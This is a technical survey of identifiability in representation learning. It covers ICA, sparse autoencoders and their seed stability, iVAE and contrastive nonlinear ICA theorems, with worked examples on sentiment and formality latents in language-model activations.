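When training fixes a network's predictions, it still leaves the last hidden layer undetermined up to an invertible linear map. Assuming that the latent variables are independent, non-negative or sparse can remove most of this freedom, because few linear maps preserve the property assumed.

### Why linear ICA needs non-Gaussian sources

This example uses the same two-unit layer, with x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ + 2z₂, but sentiment and formality now follow Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution. Whitening makes the activations uncorrelated with unit variance. It can give the familiar pair u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, but it cannot determine the rotation.

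Higher moments can, because u and v are uncorrelated but not independent. The average of u²v² would be 1 if they were independent, but it is 2.5 because a large value of one makes a large value of the other more likely.

To find the least Gaussian axes, ICA can use excess kurtosis, which for a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average fourth power minus 3. It is 0 for a normal variable and 3 for a Laplace variable. If z₁ and z₂ have excess kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂, the mixture z₁ cos α + z₂ sin α has excess kurtosis

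κ₁ cos⁴α + κ₂ sin⁴α

For two Laplace sources, this expression is 3 at α = 0, 2.25 at 22.5 degrees and 1.5 at 45 degrees, where u lies. Rotating the axes until the kurtosis peaks recovers sentiment and formality, up to order and sign. For two normal sources, the expression is 0 at every angle, so the rotation is undetermined. If only one source is normal, the rotation can still be determined, because κ₁ cos⁴α peaks at α = 0 and the other axis must be perpendicular to the first.

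Sparse variables suit ICA well. A latent variable that is active on 1% of inputs, with normally distributed strength, has an excess kurtosis of 297. An equal mixture of 100 such variables has an excess kurtosis of about 3, so mixing is easy to detect. A property like sentiment may vary smoothly and almost normally across texts. If several properties vary this way, ICA cannot separate them.

### ICA on language-model activations

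*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applied linear ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million activations per layer. On GPT-2 Small, the standard algorithm converged for only 2 of 12 layers. Scaling every activation to length 1 raised this to 8, and accepting a fit once 95% of its components had settled raised it to 10. For layers that still failed, Liu and Han halved the number of components and tried again. Convergence here means the components stop changing within one run, which is weaker than agreement between runs with different starting points.

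In the same study, excess kurtosis was close to 0 along random directions, higher along the atoms of public SAEs and highest along ICA components. The ICA result is unsurprising because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training does not directly reward non-Gaussianity.

Annotators examined 50 randomly chosen components from each model, 150 in total. They found labels for 142 and were highly confident in 127 of those labels. They also tested labels on matched prompts. One component, labelled "after", scored −22.7 at that word in "The puppy ran after the ball" and +1.5 when "through" replaced it.

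These tests make it unlikely that the labels describe a few chance examples. But they don't show that ICA's axes are the network's own variables. The method may favour narrow patterns, since components with higher kurtosis typically needed fewer preceding tokens to become active (rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models). A direction that responds to one word is also easier to label than one that depends on a long passage.

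On SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, ICA was competitive with public SAEs at detecting concepts from a few components. It was better than them at disrupting the detection of one concept while leaving others intact when Liu and Han switched off a small or moderate number of components. But ICA cannot return more components than the layer has units, so it cannot give every concept its own axis if concepts outnumber units.

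### Non-negativity and an energy penalty

A restriction on signs can also fix the axes. Zhou and Klindt prove this in Theorem 4.3 for a layer with the same number of units as latent variables, where every latent variable affects the label probabilities. Each input has one of several equally likely labels. Given the label, the latent variables follow independent exponential distributions whose means depend on the label, but the product of those means is the same for every label.

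The theorem requires non-negative activations. It applies to the networks with the smallest average squared activation, which Zhou and Klindt call energy, among those with the lowest cross-entropy loss and a fixed total variance within labels. In these networks, each unit equals one latent variable multiplied by a positive constant.

The proof starts from linear identifiability, which gives h(z) = Az with A invertible. When only one latent variable is active, the activation is a multiple of the corresponding column of A, so no entry of A can be negative. Now consider a unit that computes az₁ + bz₂, and let r₁ and r₂ be the means of z₁ and z₂ for a given label. An exponential variable with mean r has variance r² and an average square of 2r², so the unit's energy, averaged over labels, is

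2(a²E[r₁²] + b²E[r₂²]) + 2abE[r₁r₂]

The expression in parentheses is the unit's variance within labels, and the sum of this variance over all units is fixed. The last term is positive whenever a unit mixes two latent variables, so the energy is lowest when no unit does.

For example, suppose that E[r₁²] and E[r₂²] are both 1 and E[r₁r₂] is 0.8. A unit that carries only z₁, with a = 1, has an energy of 2. An equal mixture with the same variance has an energy of 2.8. If b could be negative, a mixture with a = 0.71 and b = −0.71 would have an energy of 1.2, so mixing would reduce the penalty.

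In Zhou and Klindt's experiment with five mixed latent variables, networks recovered individual axes more slowly than they recovered the variables up to a linear map. Only 3 of 10 non-negative networks reached an MCC of 0.90 within a million updates without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but all 10 did with the strongest weight decay.

They also relaxed the assumptions one at a time, starting from a setting with an MCC of 0.994. Giving the latent variables a correlation of 0.5 lowered the MCC only to 0.968. Flipping the sign of latent values with probability 0.1 lowered it to 0.770, and flipping with probability 0.5 lowered it to 0.049. Networks with an ordinary linear output still reached 0.968 with weight decay. In these experiments, non-negative latent variables mattered more than non-negative activations, and the theorem does not explain why.

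The theorem is hard to apply to the residual stream of a language model, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. Residual activations can be positive or negative, and the theorem does not cover cases with more concepts than units.

### Three sparse codes for one activation

An SAE does allow for more concepts, but limiting the number of active atoms does not guarantee a unique code, even for someone who knows every atom. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and the activation is (2, 1). Each pair of atoms reconstructs it exactly:

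| Active atoms | Code | Total size of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | (2, 1, 0) | 3 |
| First and third | (1, 0, 1.41) | 2.41 |
| Second and third | (0, −1, 2.83) | 3.83 |

Requiring non-negative coefficients rules out the last code, and the usual sparsity penalty then selects (1, 0, 1.41). But this code is wrong if the network produced the activation from the first concept at strength 2 and the second at strength 1. Feature absorption is a similar error.

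The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them with non-zero coefficients gives zero. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different codes with at most k active atoms each. The difference between two such codes would have at most 2k non-zero entries, and the dictionary would map it to zero, so 2k or fewer atoms would be linearly dependent, contradicting the assumption. In the example, no two atoms are parallel but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active atom are therefore unique, but codes with two need not be.

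In a layer with 768 units, almost every randomly chosen dictionary with more than 768 atoms has a spark of 769, so codes with 40 active atoms would easily satisfy the spark condition. But the condition guarantees uniqueness only when reconstruction is exact. If two atoms are nearly parallel, a small reconstruction error can make one look like the other.

The restricted isometry property measures how far a dictionary is from this problem. For some δ below 1, every code z with a limited number of active atoms must satisfy

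(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

where D is the matrix of atoms. Suppose two codes with k active atoms each reconstruct an activation to within ε. Their difference has at most 2k active atoms, and the two reconstructions differ by at most 2ε. If the property holds for 2k active atoms, the codes can differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ).

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 0.28. For two unit-length atoms 10 degrees apart, δ is 0.985 and the limit is 1.62, which is large enough to allow swapping one atom for the other.

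Checking the property directly is impractical. For 4,096 atoms and k = 40, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms to examine.

### More latent variables than units

Zhou and Klindt combine the spark condition with linear identifiability in Theorem 4.4. They assume that n latent variables affect the label scores only through n′ weighted sums, A*z, where n′ may be smaller than n. They also assume that at most k latent variables are active at once and that A* has spark greater than 2k. If the layer has at least n′ units, the part of its activation that affects the predictions is also a linear function of z, Az.

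The key step is to show that A and A* map the same latent vectors to zero. If Az = 0, the network gives every label the same probability. The true probabilities must then be equal too, which requires A*z = 0. The two matrices have the same rank, so the converse also holds. The spark of a matrix depends only on which vectors it maps to zero, so A and A* have the same spark, and Az determines z uniquely.

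This uniqueness holds when A is known. An SAE has to learn the atoms as well as the codes, and Zhou and Klindt's experiment shows how much harder that is. They used 16 latent variables, eight units and 64 labels, with one, two or three latent variables active at a time. Given the trained network's matrix A, sparse regression recovered all 16 variables almost perfectly. Ordinary linear regression from the activations to the latent variables had an R² of about 0.5, as expected with half as many units as variables.

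Dictionary learning, fitted to the activations alone, reached an MCC of about 0.86 with one active variable and did notably worse with two or three. With one active variable, the activations lie on 16 rays from the origin, and each ray gives the direction of one atom, so the shortfall in that case probably comes from the fitting algorithm rather than a lack of information.

Zhou and Klindt suggest that the theorem explains why SAEs succeed, but its spark condition concerns the true matrix, which nobody can inspect in a language model.

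### How closely separate sparse autoencoders match

Researchers can instead train SAEs more than once and compare the results, but published conclusions seem to conflict. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features (cited in Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*). Song and colleagues (2025) argued that TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest coefficients, learn stable dictionaries.

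Nelson and colleagues resolve part of this conflict in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* by measuring dictionaries and codes separately. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 40 active at a time, on layer 12 of Pythia-160M. After the best one-to-one matching, the atoms of two SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.813, ignoring sign. But for the same input, the matched sets of active atoms had an intersection over union of only 0.398. If both SAEs use 40 atoms, they share about 23.

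An average similarity can also hide unstable atoms. If half the atoms match perfectly and the other half have a similarity of 0.62, the average is 0.81, but only half the atoms pass a threshold of 0.7.

Ghosh and colleagues used such a threshold to study the effect of more training data. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, matching atoms separately by decoder direction and by encoder direction. The table gives their results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active atoms per batch of inputs instead of per input.

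| SAE | Training tokens | Both matchings choose the same reference atom | Both similarities also exceed 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The looser criterion is too weak to identify a feature. One matched pair satisfied it even though the atom from the smaller run responded to medical words and its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with similarity above 0.8, both atoms responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

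These percentages measure agreement with a better-trained SAE, not agreement between seeds. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same index in both dictionaries, so the runs may share their random starting values, which would make them look more alike than independent runs. Agreement also varied with architecture, with the ReLU SAEs matching their reference more often than the BatchTopK SAEs at every budget.

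Reconstruction needed far less data than the features did to come close to the reference. Two SAEs with different atoms can thus preserve a model's predictions about equally well, so the training loss may barely distinguish them. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on more and more data converge to each other if, among other conditions, every solution with the lowest expected loss has the same features. More data can bring training closer to a lowest-loss solution but cannot make that solution unique.

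The disagreement between seeds has some structure. According to Ghosh and colleagues, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov et al., 2026) found that seed-dependent features carry little information for reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. Similarly, the axes u and v differ from the sentiment and formality axes but span the same plane.

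### Changing sparse autoencoders to make them identifiable

Nelson and colleagues apply statistical identifiability to SAEs, requiring runs to agree closely on both atoms and codes, up to order and sign. Their Theorem 3.2 shows that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, every encoder that uses certain atoms has an alternative with the same reconstruction error and different active atoms. The proof generalises the three-code example by including two pairs of atoms that span the same plane. It puts all the atoms in a space of only k dimensions, which a useful SAE would not do, so the theorem shows that the problem can occur but not how often it occurs in training.

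Nelson and colleagues identify three problems with ordinary SAEs. First, coefficients cannot be negative, so a dictionary may need both an atom and its opposite. They remove this restriction with AbsTopK, an existing variant that keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values. Second, atoms active together may be too similar, so they add a new penalty that pushes the atoms responding most strongly to each input towards being orthogonal. Third, an almost linear encoder may be unable to find the best sparse code, so they replace it with one that refines its estimate in five steps. Their iSAE has the first two changes, and iSAE-ME has all three.

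Theorem 3.6 gives conditions under which two SAEs must nearly match. The restricted isometry property need only hold for the union of any two sets of atoms that occur as active sets. For each atom, there must be two active sets that have only that atom in common, and no two atoms may always occur together. The codes on each active set must also vary in all k dimensions.

The proof uses the subspaces that the active sets span. If both SAEs reconstruct the data accurately, each subspace in the first must nearly coincide with one in the second. Two subspaces with only one atom in common intersect in the line through that atom, and this line must also nearly coincide in both SAEs. The atoms therefore match one by one, with an error of at most

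4√k (1 + 2/α) ε / (ζ√(1 − δ))

Here ε bounds the reconstruction error, ζ measures how varied the codes are, and α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²). While formalising the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about the codes' variety was too weak, so they replaced it.

The theorem also requires ε to be very small. For k = 40, δ = 0.5 and inputs of length 1, ε must be below 0.01, no matter how varied the codes are. The SAEs trained on Pythia had average squared errors of 0.148 to 0.179, so a typical error was about 0.4. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not cover these SAEs, though the changes could still help in practice.

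The table gives the similarity of matched atoms, followed by the overlap of active sets, for pairs of SAEs that differ only in seed. The artificial data come from 4,096 random atoms, and DINOv2 is a vision model.

| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606, 0.113 | 0.813, 0.398 | 0.836, 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935, 0.487 | 0.873, 0.631 | 0.862, 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.933, 0.487 | 0.858, 0.526 | 0.846, 0.585 |
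| iSAE-ME | 0.999, 0.997 | 0.797, 0.375 | 0.807, 0.356 |

On artificial data, iSAE-ME is almost perfectly stable, but the comparison favours the new versions over TopK because the true coefficients take both signs. On Pythia, AbsTopK alone gave the most stable atoms and codes, and the other two changes reduced stability. On DINOv2, the new penalty raised the overlap of active sets from 0.524 to 0.585 but slightly reduced the similarity of the atoms.

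The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on both real models but the least stable codes. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the optimiser, not the architecture, is responsible. Greater stability did not clearly improve detection of known concepts on Pythia, where all four versions had accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909.

### Are reproducible features real?

One answer is that an atom's recurrence across seeds is at least evidence that it is real, because an arbitrary axis usually would not recur. iSAE-ME also reconstructed Nelson and colleagues' artificial data almost exactly, and the conditions of their theorem suggest that it found the true atoms.

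Zhou and Klindt add evidence from individual units, which do not depend on a fitted dictionary. They compared four vision models and found, in all twelve ordered pairs, that units with more interpretable responses had closer counterparts in the other model. The pattern was weaker in language models. In the visual cortex of two macaques, the corresponding correlations were 0.158 and 0.135, neither statistically significant.

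Runs can also make the same mistake because they have the same objective, as with PCA's mixtures of sentiment and formality. An SAE with the three atoms above and a penalty on the size of its coefficients would give (2, 1) the code (1, 0, 1.41) on every successful run, whichever concepts produced the activation. Nelson and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that a stable SAE recovers the process that generated the data.

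Agreement between methods with different objectives is a better reason to name an axis than stability, which may show only that the training objective has a clear optimum. Liu and Han found that ICA recovers many directions that align with SAE atoms, as well as some that no single atom captures well. But both methods tend to find directions that are strongly active on a few inputs, so their agreement could partly reflect this shared tendency.

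## Conditioning on an observed auxiliary variable

Independence constrains only the distribution of the latent variables pooled over all inputs, and the impossibility theorems show that this leaves infinitely many charts when the decoder is flexible. Most modern work on nonlinear ICA therefore adds an auxiliary variable w, an observed quantity such as time, a label or an experimental condition, on which the distribution of the latent variables depends. The decoder is the same for every value of w, so a false chart is possible only if a single change of coordinates maps every conditional distribution p(z | w) to one the model allows, and few maps do this.

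### Changing means and changing variances

Suppose a researcher records a layer's activations for sentences from several genres and uses genre as the auxiliary variable. Within each genre, sentiment z₁ and formality z₂ are independent and normally distributed. The decoder can be nonlinear.

In the first case, the genre shifts only the means, and both variances are 1. News articles have means (0, 0) and reviews have means (2, 0). The mixtures u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 then have means (1.41, 1.41) in reviews, but within each genre they are still independent with variance 1. The same is true of every rotation, however many genres the researcher adds. The shift in means rules out the twist, however, because the twist preserves the news distribution, which is centred at the origin, but distorts the review distribution, so that the new coordinates are no longer independent and normal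 for reviews.

Now suppose the means stay at 0 and the genre changes the variances. Sentiment and formality both have variance 1 in news, while in letters sentiment has variance 1 and formality has variance 4. The covariance of u and v is half the difference between the two variances, so it is 0 in news and −1.5 in letters. This rules out the 45-degree rotation, because the model requires independent coordinates in every genre. For a rotation by an angle α, the covariance in letters has absolute value 1.5 |sin 2α|, which is zero only when α is a multiple of 90 degrees. Those rotations at most reorder the axes and flip their signs.

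The rotated chart would also fit worse. In letters, u and v both have variance 2.5, and their correlation is −0.6. Treating them as independent lowers the log-likelihood by an average of 0.22 per letter. Over 100 letters the log-likelihood falls by 22, which makes the likelihood about five billion times smaller.

But the two variances have to change in different proportions. If both were 4 in letters and 9 in reviews, every genre would form a round cloud around the origin. Every rotation, as well as the twist, would leave these clouds unchanged, so knowing the genre would not help identify the axes.

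### The identifiable VAE theorem

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove a general version of this result for a model they call the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. The activations are x = f(z) + ε, where the decoder f is injective but otherwise arbitrary and the noise ε is independent of z. The n latent variables are independent given w, and each has a distribution from an exponential family:

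p(zᵢ | w) = [Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(w)] exp(Tᵢ₁(zᵢ)λᵢ₁(w) + … + Tᵢₖ(zᵢ)λᵢₖ(w))

The functions T, called sufficient statistics, do not depend on the auxiliary variable w, which affects the distribution only through the parameters λ and through Z, which normalizes the distribution. For a normal variable with mean 0 and variance σ², k is 1, the statistic is z² and the parameter is −1/(2σ²). If the mean μ also changes with w, k is 2, the statistics are z and z², and the parameters are μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²).

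The main condition of Theorem 1 is that the auxiliary variable takes at least nk + 1 values, w₀ to wₙₖ, for which the nk × nk matrix

L = (λ(w₁) − λ(w₀), …, λ(wₙₖ) − λ(w₀))

is invertible. The sufficient statistics must also be differentiable almost everywhere and linearly independent, and the Fourier transform of the noise distribution may be zero only on a set of measure zero. Gaussian noise meets this last requirement. If two such models give the same distribution of activations for every value of w, then

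T(z) = A T′(z′) + c

where T(z) lists all nk statistics, A is an invertible matrix, c is a constant vector and the primes mark the second model.

This leaves a linear ambiguity in the sufficient statistics rather than in the latent variables. Two further theorems give conditions under which A does not mix different latent variables. For k ≥ 2, Theorem 2 requires the statistics to be twice differentiable and all the decoder's second-order cross derivatives to exist. For k = 1, Theorem 3 requires the decoder's partial derivatives to be continuous and the statistic to be non-monotonic, which allows z² but excludes z. Each recovered latent variable is then an invertible function of one true latent variable. For normal variables whose means and variances both change, that function can only be a rescaling and a shift. Proposition 1 confirms that the rotation remains for normal variables when only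 their means change.

The number of values the auxiliary variable must take grows with the number of latent variables. Two latent variables require three values if only their variances change and five if their means change too. Fifty latent variables with changing means and variances require 101.

A single number can supply all of these values if it affects the latent variables differently. In an example by Khemakhem and colleagues, two latent variables have mean 0 and variances w and w². They check that L is invertible using the variances as entries, although the theorem calls for −1/(2w) and −1/(2w²). With the correct entries, L is still invertible for any three different positive values of w.

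The theorem requires continuous observations, and activations are continuous. The published paper also claimed a result for discrete data, but Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof.

### The proof for two latent variables

Two zero-mean normal latent variables need three genres, so we add reviews, in which sentiment varies more than formality.

| Genre | Variance of sentiment | Variance of formality | λ₁ | λ₂ |
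|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 1 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Letters | 1 | 4 | −1/2 | −1/8 |
| Reviews | 4 | 1 | −1/8 | −1/2 |

Subtracting the news parameters from the other two rows gives (0, 3/8) and (3/8, 0). The matrix L with these columns has determinant −9/64, so it is invertible.

The proof first removes the noise. Adding independent noise multiplies the Fourier transform of the noise-free distribution by that of the noise. Both models contain the same noise, so dividing by its transform shows that their noise-free distributions are equal too.

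Next, we take logarithms. The log-density of a noise-free activation x is the log-density of its latent vector z plus a term for how much the decoder stretches space at that point. This second term depends on x but not on the genre, so it disappears when we subtract the equation for news from the equation for another genre:

log [p(x | letters)/p(x | news)] = (3/8)z₂² − log 2  
log [p(x | reviews)/p(x | news)] = (3/8)z₁² − log 2

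The softmax derivation used the same cancellation, with labels in place of genres. The second model must give the same two log-ratios, and in that model they are weighted sums of z₁′² and z₂′² plus constants. Therefore

z₁² = a z₁′² + b z₂′² + c

for some numbers a, b and c, and a similar equation holds for z₂². Together these equations are the conclusion of Theorem 1. The matrix A of weights must be invertible, because otherwise some weighted sum of z₁² and z₂² would be the same for every input.

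The last step shows that z₁ depends on only one of the new coordinates. The left-hand side has its minimum, 0, at every point where z₁ = 0, and these points form a smooth curve in the new coordinates. If a and b were both positive, the right-hand side would have its minimum at a single point, and if either were negative, it would have no minimum. So one of them is 0 and the other is positive. If b is 0, then c is 0 and z₁ = ±√a z₁′. The same argument applies to z₂, so only the order, signs and scales of the axes remain undetermined. This step fails with shifting means, because the statistic is then z, which has no minimum.

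Khemakhem and colleagues simulated two latent variables whose means and variances changed across five time segments, the minimum that the theorem allows. The iVAE recovered the latent variables, but an ordinary VAE did not separate them well. In a test with five latent variables and 40 segments of 1,000 points each, the iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while three kinds of VAE without the auxiliary variable failed. The simulated data met the theorem's assumptions by design, so these results show that training can find the right solution, but not that real data meet the assumptions.

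### Time segments, the past and shuffled labels

Several earlier methods use the same cancellation but train a classifier instead of a VAE. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) introduced time-contrastive learning, in which the auxiliary variable is the time segment. A network learns to predict which segment each data point came from. The best possible classifier reproduces the log-ratios between segments, so its last hidden layer contains a linear mixture of the sufficient statistics, such as z₁² and z₂². Linear ICA then separates these statistics, which recovers a function of each latent variable. That function need not be invertible. For example, z₁² does not determine the sign of z₁.

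The same two researchers introduced permutation-contrastive learning in 2017. The auxiliary variable is the previous data point, and the network learns to distinguish neighbouring pairs of points from pairs drawn at random times. This method requires each latent variable to depend on its own past, but it doesn't need distributions that change over time.

Suppose sentiment and formality have variance 1 throughout a document and follow Gaussian time series, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 between neighbouring sentences. The mixtures u and v are uncorrelated within a sentence, but the covariance between u in one sentence and v in the next is (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2, which rules them out as independent series. If sentiment and formality had the same correlation at every lag, this covariance would be 0 and no rotation could be ruled out. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) report in *Nonlinear ICA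 Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* that permutation-contrastive learning can separate even identically distributed series if their dependence on the past is sufficiently non-Gaussian.

Generalized contrastive learning accepts any auxiliary variable w. It trains a network to distinguish true pairs (x, w) from pairs in which w comes from another data point. The network's output must be a sum of n terms, each combining w with one learned feature of x. With unlimited data, these features equal the latent variables up to their order and an invertible function of each.

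This theorem does not require exponential families, but it needs 2n + 1 values of w, or five for two latent variables. At every latent point, the first and second derivatives of the log-densities must change in 2n linearly independent ways across these values. Zero-mean normal variables with changing variances fail this condition because both derivatives are proportional to 1/σ². Hyvärinen and colleagues treat this case separately and leave a linear map for ICA to resolve. Khemakhem and colleagues resolve that map directly in their Theorem 3.

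| Method | Auxiliary variable | What the network learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Time-contrastive learning | Time segment | Identify the segment |
| Permutation-contrastive learning | Previous data point | Tell neighbouring pairs from random pairs |
| Generalized contrastive learning | Any observed variable | Tell true pairs from shuffled pairs |
| iVAE | Any observed variable | Model the distribution of the data for each value |

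Liu (2025), in *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows*, gives each latent variable its own auxiliary variable, the rest of its time series, which serves as its context. For example, once the rest of the sentiment series is known, formality must not help to predict sentiment at a missing time point. Liu proves that the latent variables are identifiable up to their order and an invertible function of each if the series depend on their contexts in sufficiently different ways. If two Gaussian series depend on their contexts in the same way after rescaling, the assumptions do not rule out any rotation of the two.

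A classifier can also predict the auxiliary variable well without separating the latent variables. Khemakhem and colleagues simulated data in which the mean of one observed variable changed so much between segments that the segments could be identified from that variable alone. Time-contrastive learning classified the segments accurately but did not recover the latent variables. The iVAE avoided this problem because it must model the whole distribution of the data. Similarly, a network that accurately predicts a sentence's genre may not have separated sentiment from formality in its hidden units.

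### When nobody observes the auxiliary variable

The auxiliary variable doesn't have to be observed if the decoder is less flexible. In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) assume that the latent variables follow a mixture of Gaussian clusters and that the decoder is piecewise affine, as networks with ReLU units are. Each data point's cluster serves as the auxiliary variable. The researcher doesn't need to know it, or even how many clusters there are.

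A single standard normal cluster shows how the decoder helps. A change of coordinates between two such models is piecewise affine, so it cannot be the twist. On each piece it must preserve the normal density, so it must be a rotation or reflection about the origin. If two neighbouring pieces had different maps, those maps could agree along the boundary only if they differed by a reflection across it, but this would fold the space and make the change of coordinates non-invertible. The same rotation or reflection must therefore apply everywhere.

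With more clusters, Kivva and colleagues recover the latent distribution and the decoder up to an affine map under suitable conditions on the decoder, even if the latent variables are dependent within clusters. To recover individual axes up to order, scale and shift, they also assume independence within clusters. In the genre example, news and letters would then rule out the 45-degree rotation even if the sentences were unlabelled.

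*Identifiability of Potentially Degenerate Gaussian Mixture Models With Piecewise Affine Mixing* (Xu, Lachapelle and Magliacane, 2026) replaces independence with sparsity. In its model, some latent variables may be constant within a cluster, which makes the cluster flat. If the flat clusters do not meet, a different affine map can apply to each. A single map applies to all of them if they share a point and lie along directions from one common basis.

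To fix the individual axes, Xu and colleagues require that, for every latent variable, each of the others is active in at least one cluster where that variable is inactive. Three latent variables that are active in pairs meet this condition, since the pair that leaves out any one of them contains the other two. Hierarchical features, which lead to absorption in SAEs, do not meet it. For example, no cluster contains "short" without "starts with S".

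Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, argue that results for piecewise-affine decoders are brittle. With enough pieces, a ReLU network can approximate the twist arbitrarily closely. The twisted and untwisted models then produce almost the same data, even though they are distinguishable under the theorem. The researchers generated data from two normal latent variables with such a network as the decoder, and started a VAE at the true solution. Training moved the VAE from this solution to a simple orthogonal map.

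Buchholz and Schölkopf also prove a more robust result for independent, non-Gaussian latent variables and decoders that nearly preserve distances, the setting in which Nelson and colleagues applied ICA. If the decoder departs only slightly from preserving distances exactly, the error in the recovered variables is also small. This is somewhat reassuring for layers with many units, because Buchholz and Schölkopf construct random decoders that come closer to preserving distances as the number of observed variables grows. But they did not study auxiliary variables, finite samples or latent variables that are only approximately independent.

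### Latent variables that do not respond

If a latent variable's parameters are the same for every value of the auxiliary variable w, the matrix L has a row of zeros. L is then not invertible, so the iVAE theorem does not apply.

The axes may still be identifiable, because the condition on L is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the researcher has only news and letters, so that sentiment has variance 1 throughout. The log-ratio between the two genres is (3/8)z₂² − log 2, so formality is determined up to sign and scale by the argument about minima. At any given level of formality, the second coordinate must then be a smooth invertible function of sentiment, and it must be normal with the same distribution at every level. Only a rescaling and a shift of sentiment, the same at every level of formality, can meet these requirements.

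Two unresponsive latent variables are a serious problem. Let z₃ be the certainty with which a sentence makes its claim, also standard normal in every genre and independent of the others. The researcher can rotate sentiment and certainty by an angle that depends on formality:

z₁′ = z₁ cos φ(z₂) + z₃ sin φ(z₂)  
z₃′ = −z₁ sin φ(z₂) + z₃ cos φ(z₂)

The new pair is still standard normal at every level of formality, so this change preserves the distribution in every genre. This holds for any smooth function φ, and the change can make each new coordinate depend on all three factors. A flexible decoder can compensate for the change, so only the formality axis is meaningful.

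Researchers can check a fitted iVAE for this problem, because its prior shows how each latent variable depends on w. If two or more latent variables barely depend on w, their axes are unreliable, even if the model's other axes are reliable.

### Labels that depend on the latent variables

The latent variables must be independent given the auxiliary variable, but they can be dependent overall if the auxiliary variable is their common cause. For example, if some genres are both more positive and more formal than others, sentiment and formality correlate across the data set but can be independent within each genre.

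Conditioning on a label that depends on the latent variables can instead make independent latent variables dependent. Suppose sentiment z₁ and formality z₂ are independent and standard normal, and an editor's score equals z₁ + z₂ plus independent standard normal noise. Among sentences with the same score, the more positive ones tend to be less formal, because a higher value of one variable leaves less of the score to come from the other. Given the score, z₁ and z₂ each have variance 2/3 and their covariance is −1/3, so their correlation is −0.5.

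The mixtures u and v, however, are independent given the score, because the score depends only on u. A model that requires conditional independence therefore rules out the true axes but can allow u and v. More data would only strengthen the evidence against the true axes under this model.

Conditioning on such a label preserves conditional independence if the latent variables were independent to begin with and the probability of the label is a product of factors, each involving only one latent variable. A score that depends on sentiment alone meets this condition, as does a pair of scores that measure sentiment and formality with separate errors. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022), by Lyu and Fu, describes another possible auxiliary variable, a second, slightly perturbed view of the same item. This view also preserves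 conditional independence if the perturbation acts on each latent variable separately. Khemakhem and colleagues list noisy class labels among the possible auxiliary variables, but a researcher would need to know how the annotators chose the labels before using them.

### Weak effects and finite samples

In practice, conditional independence will hold only approximately. How much this matters depends on how strongly the auxiliary variable affects the latent variables. Suppose that sentiment and formality are uncorrelated in news but have a covariance of 0.1 in letters. If their variances in letters are 1 and 4, the axes that make them uncorrelated in both genres are only 1.9 degrees away from the true ones. If the variances are 1 and 1.1, the axes are 32 degrees away, and each substantially mixes sentiment and formality.

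Weak effects also require more data. With variances of 1 and 4, 13 letters are enough for an average log-likelihood difference of 3 between the true axes and the 45-degree rotation. With variances of 1 and 1.1, it takes about 2,600. These figures are optimistic, since they compare only two charts and assume the researcher knows everything else about the model.

Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proposes a general formula for generalized contrastive learning. To reach an MCC of at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of samples should be proportional to

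(d + log(1/δ))/(ε²Δ)

where d is the number of latent variables and Δ measures how diversely the auxiliary variable affects them. Halving the error would take four times as many samples, and halving the diversity would take twice as many. Jiang credits Lyu and Fu with the first finite-sample result for this method and claims to improve on it with upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant.

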